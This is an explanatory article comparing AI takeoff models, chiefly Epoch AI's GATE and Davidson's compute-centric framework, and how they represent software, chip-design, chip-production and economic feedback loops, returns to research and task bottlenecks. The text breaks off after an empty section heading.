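# Which feedback loops AI takeoff models include: software, chip design and chip production

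## How AI progress can speed up further AI progress

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it, or from roughly human ability to something far beyond. Economists and AI researchers estimate its length with takeoff models, which are sets of equations that relate the ability of AI systems to the research, computer chips and money that go into them. Their estimates range from a few months to a few decades, partly because modellers include different feedback loops, the chains of causes by which more capable AI leads to still more capable AI.

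The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965: designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies the repeated process in which one system builds a second, which builds a third. Good also left out the premise that the gain in research ability from better machines must outweigh any added difficulty in finding further improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and add that a shortage of some other input, such as human labour or data, can also hold back the process.

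Companies now hand part of this work to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the developer Anthropic, where AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision was much smaller, but it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

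### Effective compute

Researchers improve AI either by using more computation or by developing better software. GPT-3, for instance, was basically a larger GPT-2, yet it could write working computer code, which GPT-2 could not. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, uses "software" to mean nearly everything except the hardware: the structure of the AI system, the training algorithm, the methods for obtaining good data, and the tools and prompts around the finished model.

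Effective compute is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, which puts both kinds of improvement on one scale. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of computation. Five years later it has three times as many chips, and its new algorithms need only a tenth as many operations to get the same result. Physical computation has risen to 300 units and effective compute to 3,000.

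Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used the tenfold gain between 2020 and 2025 as an illustration in its 2023 framework for modelling takeoff. Measured progress can be faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Physical computation depends in turn on how much a company spends and how much computation a dollar buys, so Open Philanthropy writes:

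effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute grows sixfold if software efficiency doubles, computation per dollar rises by half and spending doubles. The formula treats every software advance as equivalent to extra chips, which is a simplification. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. No single multiplier can describe an advance like this.

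### Four feedback loops

In the software loop, AI does research on algorithms, data and training methods. This research produces better software, which lets the same chips train a more capable model and run more copies of it. Those copies then do more and better research. People do much of this research today, and the process runs in one direction, from researchers to better AI. It becomes a loop as AI takes over the researchers' work, which can happen without new chips.

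In the chip technology loop, AI does some of the research and design work at firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that manufacturers use. This work increases the computation that each chip or each dollar provides. The extra computation is used to train and run better AI, which then helps with further chip research. A weak version of this loop has existed for decades, since engineers design new chips with software that runs on older ones.

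Making more chips of an existing design also speeds up AI progress. In this chip production loop, AI and robots build chip factories, the factories make more chips, and those chips run more and better AI, which directs further building. The loop requires physical work as well as intelligence, such as pouring concrete and installing machines. If robots can do all of that work, twice as many robots can build about twice as many factories and robots.

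In the economic loop, more capable AI raises a company's revenue or a country's output, the owners invest part of the gain in chips and research, and that investment produces more capable AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* illustrates the incentive with a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but could earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it did the work of a skilled office worker. It also reports that the leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. These figures are consistent with an economic loop, but it is unclear from them how much of the revenue came from the added computing power, because software improved over the same years.

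Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, group these mechanisms into technological feedback, where progress in one field of research helps another, and economic feedback, where higher output pays for more research. The distinction matters in a case Cunningham and colleagues describe, where AI becomes very good at optimising algorithms but gains little in the broader abilities that customers pay for. The software loop would then speed up with little change in the economic loop.

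### What it means for a model to include a loop

Every takeoff model includes software and chips in some form. A model contains a feedback loop for one of them if raising the level of AI capability, with the other settings unchanged, speeds up the relevant research or production. Whether it does depends on which quantities are exogenous, meaning the modeller supplies their values over time, and which are endogenous, meaning the model computes them from other quantities.

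Chip supply is exogenous in a model if the modeller sets it in advance, either as a fixed number or as a curve, such as one that doubles every year. A jump in AI capability then doesn't change the supply, so the model has no chip feedback loop, even if a steep curve produces very fast progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, deliberately fixes the stock of chips, on the grounds that chips are unlikely to respond within the short period that an intelligence explosion might take.

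A model can instead let chip supply depend only on money. In an extension of Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, AI raises output, which finances more computation. This makes chip supply endogenous and adds the economic loop. But an AI that got better at designing chips would increase the supply only if it also raised output, because the supply equation does not include design ability.

In the third treatment, the supply responds to AI doing the work. In Open Philanthropy's framework, AI takes over more hardware research tasks as it improves, which speeds up hardware progress even on an unchanged budget. A modeller can choose among the three treatments separately for software research, chip research and factory construction. Two models that both include hardware may therefore predict quite different effects from the same advance in AI.

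### Diminishing returns and the meaning of r

Progress does not necessarily accelerate in a takeoff model that includes a feedback loop, because researchers can find each idea only once and tend to find the easy ones early. Tadepalli gives two examples of large, one-time gains in AI: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

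Economists use one number, the returns to research (r), to summarise the combined effect of growing research effort and harder problems. It is the number of times research output doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If doubling all the research ever done on AI software makes the software four times as efficient, output has doubled twice, so r is 2. If the software becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient, r is 0.5.

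Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Research effort can then grow only through better software, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the effort. Say 200 units of research have accumulated and AI adds 2 units a month, which is growth of 1%. When the total reaches 400, growth of 1% requires 4 units a month. AI can supply them only if its software has become at least twice as efficient, which depends on r.

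| Cumulative research | Monthly research if r = 0.5 | Monthly research if r = 1 | Monthly research if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 (growth 1%) | 2 (growth 1%) | 2 (growth 1%) |
| 400 | 2.8 (growth 0.7%) | 4 (growth 1%) | 8 (growth 2%) |
| 800 | 4 (growth 0.5%) | 8 (growth 1%) | 32 (growth 4%) |

The growth rates for r = 1 and r = 2 come from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), and those for r = 0.5 follow from the same arithmetic. The loop still exists when r is 0.5, because better AI does more research. But the monthly amount of research only doubles, from 2 to 4, while the total quadruples, so the growth rate halves. Growth stays exponential when r is 1, and the growth rate rises when r is above 1.

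Chan and colleagues derive the same threshold from an equation that economists use for innovation. Let A be the quality of the software and E the research effort. The rate of improvement is

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

where λ (lambda) measures how much a larger research effort speeds up progress, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI supplies all the effort on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A. Substituting this and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is to say if r = λ/β is above 1.

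If λ is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months, the length of later doublings depends on β. If β is 2, so that r is 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months. If β is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If β is 0.5, so that r is 2, the first four doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half years.

That last result can't be literally true, because physical limits must eventually push r below 1 and the equation ignores the minimum time that a round of improvement takes. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a quantity to reach infinity on a particular date, and reads such a curve as a description that may fit for a while and then fail. Still, growth has accelerated for a long time in other cases. Forethought gives the example of the human population, whose successive doublings from 200 million took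 about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people produced more food and more ideas for producing food, so for most of history the returns were above 1.

Not all authors measure the same thing when they report r. Chan and colleagues hold chips fixed and so count only research labour as input, which gives a lower r than counting all spending would. Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 in both versions, but a returns figure of 2 can correspond to an exponent of 1.5. Published estimates for AI software lie on both sides of the threshold.

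If r is below 1, progress slows after AI has taken over the research, but r doesn't determine how fast progress is at the moment of the takeover. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Progress could therefore jump to a much higher speed and then gradually slow.

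### Tasks left to humans

All of this assumed that AI does all the research. Until it does, people still do some of the tasks, and those tasks can hold back the rest because research tasks complement one another. For example, a thousand times as much code is of limited use if the same few people must still decide which experiments to run. A bottleneck task is one that AI cannot do and that the rest of the work depends on.

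Tadepalli observes that models that treat research effort as a single quantity imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and distinguishes AI's capability, the share of tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computation.

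Suppose AI can do half of the tasks, and the supply of AI labour is unlimited. The human staff moves to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. If no task can make up for another, research output at most doubles, however many chips the company adds. Tadepalli's own setting allows some substitution between tasks, and the formula then gives a ceiling of about six times the output of the human staff alone. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is about 370 times that output.

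If AI can do more tasks but does not become more efficient, output is limited instead by how much labour the available chips can supply. Suppose they can supply only as much as the human staff. Once AI can do half of the tasks, people and machines are all fully occupied, and total output is twice what the staff could produce alone. Automating the other half adds no labour, so output stays at that level.

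In Tadepalli's model with chips and staff held fixed, progress keeps accelerating indefinitely only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the pace. AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking quickly. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in the wider economy if automation advances fast enough. How fast it will advance is an empirical question, but Chan and colleagues find no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would limit the rest.

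## GATE: growth through investment in chips and research

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is a model of the world economy in which AI raises output and part of that output pays for better AI. The research institute Epoch AI released it in March 2025 with an interactive version. *GATE* (2025), by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, contains the equations. The model includes a strong economic loop, but better AI speeds up research on software and chips only by making more money available for that research.

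A single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, runs the economy in GATE and tries to give people the best possible consumption over the long run. Each year the planner divides world output among five uses:

consumption + ordinary capital + chips + hardware research + software research ≤ output

Ordinary capital means buildings, machines and other equipment unrelated to AI. Spending on chips also covers data centres and chip factories. By default, the planner foresees how automation will unfold and can invest years before the returns arrive.

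### From investment to effective compute

Spending on chips adds to Q, the amount of computation that the world's AI chips can do in a year:

dQ/dt = I_q × H − δ × Q

Here I_q is the yearly investment that actually turns into chips. H is hardware efficiency, the computation per year that a dollar of chips provides. δ (delta) is the share of the stock that wears out each year, which Epoch sets at 30%. Multiplying the stock by software efficiency, S, gives effective compute, C:

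C = Q × S

The full model also caps Q, because the Earth can get rid of only so much waste heat, but the cap matters only at vastly larger scales.

Better software raises C faster than better hardware, because new software runs on every existing chip, while a new chip design helps only with new purchases. Suppose the world has 100 units of computation, loses 30 a year to wear and buys 30 to replace them. If software efficiency doubles, effective compute doubles at once. If hardware efficiency doubles, the same money buys 60 new units, and the stock a year later is 130. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, calls this distinction critical and knows of no earlier economic model that includes it.

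That example ignored adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. In GATE the planner pays a larger sum, I_Q, to obtain I_q worth of chips:

I_Q = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(a × I_q × H / Q + 1)^χ − 1]

The term I_q × H / Q is the new computation as a share of the existing stock. The timescale a is two years by default, and χ (chi), which determines how steeply costs rise, is 4. These values give the following costs:

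| Computation added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost, relative to a world without adjustment costs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.75 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

Raising the growth rate of the chip stock from 50% to 100% doubles the number of new chips but multiplies their total cost by more than five. Adjustment costs therefore limit the stock's percentage growth rate, however much money is available.

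Erdil and colleagues based the two-year timescale on data from 635 chip factory projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. They chose the exponent of 4 by judgement, because they expect lithography machines, advanced packaging and specialised chemicals to be harder to scale up than ordinary industry, for which they use an exponent of 2. Golub considers the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a fuller justification.

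GATE has no separate equation for factories. The money for them is part of I_Q, and the adjustment costs represent the time it takes to build them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a review that Epoch published as *Comments from Ryan*, thinks GATE shows better than earlier takeoff models how automation earns money that then pays for more factories. But Greenblatt could not tell whether AI can change how fast factories are built. In the equation it can't, because a and χ are constants. Robots that halved construction time would not make it cheaper to expand the stock, so GATE includes only the financial part of the chip production loop.

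### From effective compute to output

The planner uses part of the effective compute to train AI and the rest to run it. More training increases the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. According to Epoch AI's documentation, this share is about 10% when the simulation begins. It starts to rise once training has used roughly 10^30.5 operations and reaches 100% at 10^36.5, so each tenfold increase in between adds about 15 percentage points. By default, using 100 times as much computation to run a system has the same effect as using ten times as much to train it, up to a limit.

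The 10^36.5 threshold comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and Epoch's plausible range is 10^33 to 10^41. The documentation lists the threshold among the settings that most affect the results.

The computation left for running AI supports "digital workers". Their number on a given task is the computation assigned to the task divided by the computation that it takes to match one person there. Human workers move to the tasks AI can't yet do. With the default settings, output is

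Y = A × T^(1−α) × K^α

where Y is output, K is ordinary capital and α (alpha), which is 0.35, is the weight of capital in production. A is general productivity, which stays constant. T is total labour, human and digital, combined across all tasks:

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

T_i is the labour on task i, and the integral runs over all tasks from the easiest to the hardest to automate. The exponent ρ (rho) is −0.65, so extra labour on one task makes up poorly for a shortage on another. If AI can do 30% of tasks, for example, even an unlimited number of digital workers raises total labour to only about 2.5 times what people could supply alone.

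Golub's main criticism is that ρ stays fixed throughout a simulation. AI systems that start by doing routine work for experts might later supervise or replace them, which would change how much human tasks hold back the other tasks.

Higher output completes the economic loop by giving the planner more to invest the following year, but the planner invests heavily even before output rises. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best plan in GATE invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project was a $500 billion commitment. The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and under full automation much of that money would go to whoever owns the AI.

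GATE has optional settings that make the planner uncertain about how far automation can go and reduce the perceived payoff from research. With both switched on, initial investment falls from 24% of output to about 15%, still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including future regulation and the unknown cost of automating physical work, but can't say which matters most. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) calls the default investment figure unrealistic and notes that the model lets AI replace people in every task without robots. The economic loop in GATE is therefore probably too strong in the first years.

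### Only money enters the research equations

Research raises software efficiency S and hardware efficiency H. The growth rate of each depends on research spending and on how much progress has already happened:

(dS/dt) / S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × I_S^(λ_S)

(dH/dt) / H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × I_H^(λ_H)

I_S and I_H are the planner's yearly spending on software and hardware research. The exponent λ has the same role as in Chan and colleagues' equation, with spending as the research effort, and φ (phi) replaces their β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The constants θ_S and θ_H (theta) make the initial growth rates match observed rates. A further factor, left out here, reduces growth to zero as efficiency approaches a physical limit.

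Neither equation contains the share of tasks that AI can do or the number of digital workers, so AI affects research only through the budget. If AI went from doing 30% of the economy's tasks to 60% while research budgets stayed the same, software and chips would not improve any faster. Digital workers raise output, which lets the planner spend more on research, and the prospect of further automation gives the planner a reason to do so.

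Extra research spending speeds up software progress only slightly. The default λ_S is 0.14, so doubling the research budget raises the growth rate of software efficiency by about 10%, from 70% a year to 77%. The default φ_S is 0.32, so each doubling of software efficiency cuts that growth rate by a fifth, and spending would have to rise almost fivefold to offset the cut. The returns to software research spending are 0.14 / 0.32, or about 0.44. Epoch's documentation gives 1.25, but that figure is for research labour.

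A simple model from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, shows what a direct link looks like. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, research output is

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is human research labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do and C is physical compute, while α and ζ (zeta) measure the returns to labour and compute. Raising f from 50% to 75% doubles the number of people on each remaining task, so research speeds up even if nobody spends another dollar. METR's model lacks GATE's economic loop, however, because its supply of computing power is exogenous.

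Software research in GATE also uses no chips. The planner can assign computation to training AI or to running it on economic tasks, but not to experiments. Erdil and colleagues estimated the initial software research budget by multiplying 50,000 researchers by a salary of $100,000. The result, $5 billion a year, leaves out the cost of experiments. Greenblatt objects to this omission and believes that AI companies use more computation for research than for either training or useful work.

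### Does GATE model the automation of AI research?

Some AI forecasters describe GATE as a model of automated AI research. They say that it divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and that the share of those tasks AI can do and the computation available for experiments determine how fast software improves.

This description is partly correct. GATE divides work into tasks that AI takes over as training grows, and the idea of a gap between the first major automation and full automation comes from Open Philanthropy's 2023 framework. GATE also uses a standard equation for research with diminishing returns, and AI progress in the model leads to faster research later. But the tasks are those of the whole economy. The share that AI can do enters the equation for output but not the equations for research, and the model does not include experiments. The description fits the 2023 framework,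 where AI takes over research tasks directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) more accurately describes GATE as a model of the feedback between AI development and the economy.

On a more generous reading, a larger research budget in GATE could stand for more AI researchers, because the planner buys research with a single good that people and AI produce together. Erdil and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that spending becomes a more relevant measure of research effort as AI replaces human researchers. But even on this reading, research cannot speed up until AI has raised output or the planner has moved money away from something else. GATE has no variable for AI's ability to do research specifically, so an AI that excelled at research but could do nothing else would have no effect.

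The exponent λ_S is also based on human researchers. Erdil and colleagues start from 0.4, an estimate of the returns to human labour on the chess program Stockfish, and multiply it by 0.35 because extra money buys a less than proportional amount of extra labour. A company that could copy AI researchers might get much more labour for its money. Users can raise λ_S to as much as 1, but the new value applies to the whole simulation, including the early years when people do most of the research.

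### Why Epoch left out AI researchers

Erdil and colleagues say they use total spending because it is simpler than tracking human and AI labour separately. They add that users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck can lower λ.

The GATE paper gives a different reason for keeping general productivity, A, constant. Letting AI speed up research in every field would often produce growth that accelerates without limit. The planner's problem would then be hard to solve because future consumption would have no upper bound. The model would also need further limits on energy and raw materials. The paper acknowledges that leaving out this effect may make its growth estimates too low.

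Two contributors to GATE, Erdil and Barnett, also argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that automated research matters less than many people think. They point out that a researcher's job requires much more than reasoning, including acting independently and keeping track of a long project. They expect that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too. If so, research and the wider economy would automate at about the same time, and leaving a separate stage of automated research out of a model would matter less. Erdil and Barnett do not present this as the reason for GATE's design. The argument is about when research will be automated, and AI researchers could still speed up software progress once they existed.

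### Results close to full automation

Epoch warns in its documentation that GATE is likely to make poor predictions close to and after full automation. In the model, training is valuable because it increases the share of tasks that AI can do and makes the harder ones cheaper to run. Once AI can do every task that people do, and running costs are as low as possible, more training has no benefit, so the planner stops training. Real developers would probably continue, because AI might learn to do valuable things that no person can. Greenblatt argues that GATE's assumptions effectively leave out AI that is faster or better than people, and considers this a fatal flaw for a model of takeoff.

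The missing research link also matters most at this stage, when a software loop would be strongest. In METR's formula, going from 90% to 99% automation puts ten times as many people on each remaining task. In GATE, the same step affects research only through the budget.

For any given level of spending, the omission makes AI progress too slow, and it makes a rapid software takeoff almost impossible. Under the paper's default settings, once software is 100 times as efficient as at the start, it is halfway to the assumed limit of 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. To keep efficiency growing at the original 70% a year, the planner would then have to spend about five million times the initial $5 billion, or more than 200 times the world's initial output. If AI did the research, better software would increase the research effort without any extra spending. Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE rules out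 a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, since software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy also grew by something like 1,000%.

Other simplifications make progress too fast. GATE leaves out shortages of training data and the need for robots, and its planner invests far more than real companies do. Potlogea and Ho think the economic growth it predicts for the first few years is much too high. A user therefore can't correct GATE's dates just by moving them all earlier to allow for automated research.

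Epoch AI recommends using GATE to study general patterns and warns that its numbers are much less reliable. The numbers are not Epoch's own forecasts, and some may be errors, because the program that solves the model improves a plan gradually and can stop at a poor one. Epoch suggests changing the settings slightly to check whether a surprising result persists. Greenblatt tried the online version and found that even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the takeoff Greenblatt considers most likely, and suspected that no settings could produce a takeoff that fast.

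## The compute-centric framework: AI speeds up both software and chip research

An earlier model included the direct link between AI and research that GATE lacks. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023), then at Open Philanthropy, used a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long the world would take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. The model was an early attempt to combine the software loop, the chip technology loop and the economic loop in one set of equations. Epoch AI wrote the code. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Epoch AI, introduced a website where anyone can run the model with other settings.

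The median forecast in 2023, based on data that mostly ended in 2022, was about three years. That forecast is now historical, but the way the model connects AI to research does not depend on it.

Davidson counts work as cognitive if a person could do it remotely or if the brain does it. A plumber does cognitive work when deciding which pipe to replace, but not when turning the wrench. He weights each task by its share of the wages people earned in 2020. In this framework, AI can do a task if companies could profitably hand it over with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

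### One step of the simulation

The model moves forward in short steps, and each step runs as follows:

1. The model multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending to get the effective compute in the world's largest training run.
2. The size of that run determines which tasks AI can do. With Davidson's central settings, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after a run of 10^32 operations and all of them after 10^36, assuming the algorithms of 2020.
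3. The model checks whether the world has enough computation to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. It nearly always does.
4. AI joins people in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy.
5. Research raises software efficiency and computation per dollar, while higher output raises spending. The next training run is larger, and the cycle starts again.

Davidson puts the gap between 20% and 100% at four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but the evidence is weak and he considers anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size would cover the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in people and animals suggest about two. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's assessment, treats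 the gap as the most important setting in the model. Davidson ranks it second, after the amount of computation that full automation requires.

Between the two points, each tenfold increase in effective compute unlocks more tasks than the one before.

### How the model combines people and AI

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* starts with a simplified formula for the amount of software research done in a year:

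I = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. As f rises from 0 to 1, research shifts from depending only on the human workforce, which grows slowly, to depending only on effective compute, which grows much faster.

Chip research also needs laboratories and equipment, K, which AI cannot replace:

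I = K^0.3 × (L^(1−f) × C^f)^0.7

The formula for world output has the same form, except that both exponents are 0.5, because buildings and machines matter more in the economy as a whole.

These formulas understate how much an unautomated task can hold back the others. The simulation itself uses a formula of the same type as GATE's for total labour, which for cognitive work amounts to

I = [(1−f) × (L / (1−f))^ρ + f × (C / f)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

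Here L / (1−f) is the number of people on each task that AI can't do, and C / f is the amount of AI labour, in human equivalents, on each task that AI can do. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes bottlenecks slightly weaker than in GATE, where ρ is −0.65.

The formula gives the following increases in research, compared with what the same staff could do without AI:

| Share of tasks AI does | AI only matches people on each task | AI does ten times as much on each task | Unlimited AI labour |
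|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4.6 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 17 times | 64 times |

The outer columns match the limits Davidson reports, and the middle column follows from the same formula. In the first column, the whole gain comes from people moving to the remaining tasks.

Davidson expects AI labour to be plentiful, since computation is cheap compared with salaries. He also roughly guesses that an AI researcher that matched a person at each task would gain a factor of three from working around the clock, two from staying motivated and ten from thinking faster. In the model, AI therefore produces about 60 times the research output that its raw ability would suggest.

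Equipment limits how much AI can speed up research and raise output. Davidson's "wild guess" is that if unlimited AI labour did all the cognitive work but the world had no additional equipment, chip research would speed up about 100-fold and world output would rise about sixfold. In software research, the equivalent limit is the computation available for experiments.

### From research to better software and chips

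Software efficiency and computation per dollar both depend on all the research done so far:

efficiency = constant × (cumulative research)^r

Davidson sets the exponent, the returns to research, at 1.25 for software and 5.2 for chips. Doubling cumulative software research would therefore make software about 2.4 times as efficient, while doubling cumulative chip research would increase the computation a dollar buys about 37-fold.

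The figure for chips, 5.2, comes from graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI runs on. It is the ratio of two growth rates from 2006 to 2022, when their computation per dollar grew by 28% a year and cumulative research spending grew by 5.4% a year. The ratio depends on the period, and the *Takeoff speeds report* gives 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018.

The figure for software is much less certain. The efficiency of image-recognition algorithms grew by 52% a year between 2012 and 2020, while research input grew by perhaps 20%, which implies returns of about 2.5. Davidson halved this, reasoning that researchers can test ideas on image recognition quickly but had never trained an AI that could do every cognitive task. In runs that sample the uncertainty, the value ranges from 0.8 to 5, so it can fall on either side of the threshold of 1.

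Suppose that 1,000 units of software research have accumulated and the human staff adds 100 a year. Without AI, the total rises by 10% in a year and software becomes 13% more efficient. If AI takes over half of the tasks and does ten times as much on each as a person would, the table shows that the same staff produces 460 units that year. The total then rises by 46%, and software becomes about 60% more efficient.

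That gain lets the same chips run 60% more AI researchers in the next round and makes the next training run effectively 60% larger. The larger training run adds about four percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, based on the average rate of increase as that share goes from 20% to 100%.

The example leaves out crowding. Twice as many researchers in a given year usually make less than twice the progress, and the simulation includes a penalty for this. A larger penalty delays the benefit of extra research but doesn't change Davidson's predicted long-run growth, because the same historical data then imply higher returns. The simulation also reduces both returns towards zero as technology approaches physical limits.

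Human investment also grows, at rates Davidson sets by hand. Once AI can do about 6% of cognitive tasks, governments and companies "wake up" to its value. Growth in the people and equipment used for chip research then rises from about 4% a year to 17%, and growth in the number of software researchers rises from 20% to 25%. The share of the world's chips used by the largest training run also roughly triples each year, up to a limit of about a tenth.

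### How chips enter the model

The model treats the world's computing capacity as one stock, Q, which grows with each year's purchases:

Q next year = Q this year + Y × s × H

Y is world output, s is the share of it that buyers spend on chips, and H is the computation a dollar buys. AI raises H directly by doing chip research, but it increases the number of chips only by raising Y.

Davidson also sets the growth of s by hand, at about 19% a year after the wake-up. Spending on chips then grows by 22% a year if the economy grows at an ordinary 3%, and by 24% if AI raises economic growth to 5%. The 22% is an estimate of how fast manufacturers could expand if money were no obstacle. It is based on the recent growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of munitions production in the Second World War, which was mostly between 20% and 45%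 a year.

The framework uses spending on chips to measure their number and computation per dollar to measure their quality. This works only if the price of a chip stays the same. A new factory often makes a different kind of chip, so it is hard to say how much of its output counts as more chips and how much as better ones. Davidson writes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that this part of the framework "feels conceptually confused". The model also doesn't distinguish AI chips from other chips.

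As in GATE, a better chip design helps only with new purchases. An optional setting adds a delay between research and production to represent the time needed to upgrade or build factories. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing capacity and buys 25 more each year. If AI doubles the computation a dollar buys and production starts immediately, capacity reaches 150 after one year and 200 after two. With a one-year delay, it reaches 125 and then 175.

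The model does not include robots. Each task is either cognitive, in which case AI can eventually do it, or permanently assigned to machines and buildings. Davidson says a better model would include a second process in which robots take over physical labour.

The model lets AI concentrate on software and chip design but not on building chip factories, which speeds up only as much as the economy as a whole. Davidson calls this assumption conservative because demand for chips would probably draw AI into manufacturing them. The framework therefore has a strong feedback loop for chip technology, but more chips come only from more spending. A 2025 analysis treated chip production as a separate loop.

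The omission matters most late in a takeoff, when AI labour is abundant but machines and buildings are scarce. In the simulation, the stock of machines and buildings takes many decades to start doubling every year. Davidson considers this unrealistic and expects that, much sooner than that, billions of AI systems could design robot factories able to copy themselves within a year.

Another cause of the delay is that AI in the model speeds up research on software and chips but not on anything else, such as construction or robotics, so general productivity follows a path fixed in advance. Davidson argued that this omission would make little difference at first, because extra workers raise output immediately while extra research takes years to raise it. The 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues returns to the links between fields of research.

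### Acceleration before full automation

The strongest argument for the framework is that AI doesn't need to do all the research to speed it up. An AI that can do a third of the tasks helps build one that can do half, which helps build one that can do them all.

The simplified formulas show roughly when AI's contribution starts to matter. AI's contribution to the growth of software research is the share of tasks it does multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100%, or about 2.7-fold a year, AI that does a quarter of the tasks adds 25 percentage points to the growth rate. Davidson expects about the same from hiring more people. In chip research, AI also matches the contribution of growing human investment when it does about a quarter of the tasks. It contributes less than in software because chip research also needs equipment,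 but human investment grows more slowly too. For spending on chips, the share is about 45%, because half of world output depends on machines and buildings. Bottlenecks raise all of these shares, and Davidson suggests about 35% as a more realistic figure for software.

In the 2023 simulations, progress accelerated well before full automation. The table gives median doubling times in years:

| Years before full automation | Computation per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
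|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Two years before the end, chips and software were both improving more than twice as fast as they had been eight years earlier. The figures for world output are probably too optimistic, because the model assumes that companies adopt AI without delay. Davidson also ran scenarios without AI's contribution, and estimates that AI made the transition about 2.5 times as fast overall.

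In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, partly because he expected a slightly weaker AI to transform the world before an extremely powerful one arrived. Davidson agrees that progress will probably be continuous, but points out that the weaker AI might arrive only shortly before the stronger one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

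Partial automation also creates a trade-off between the length of a takeoff and its date. Suppose the requirement for full automation stays at 10^36 operations. If AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^30 operations rather than 10^34, takeoff lasts longer because the gap to full automation is larger. But AI also starts to help with research much sooner, so full automation arrives earlier.

### Objections to the way the loops work

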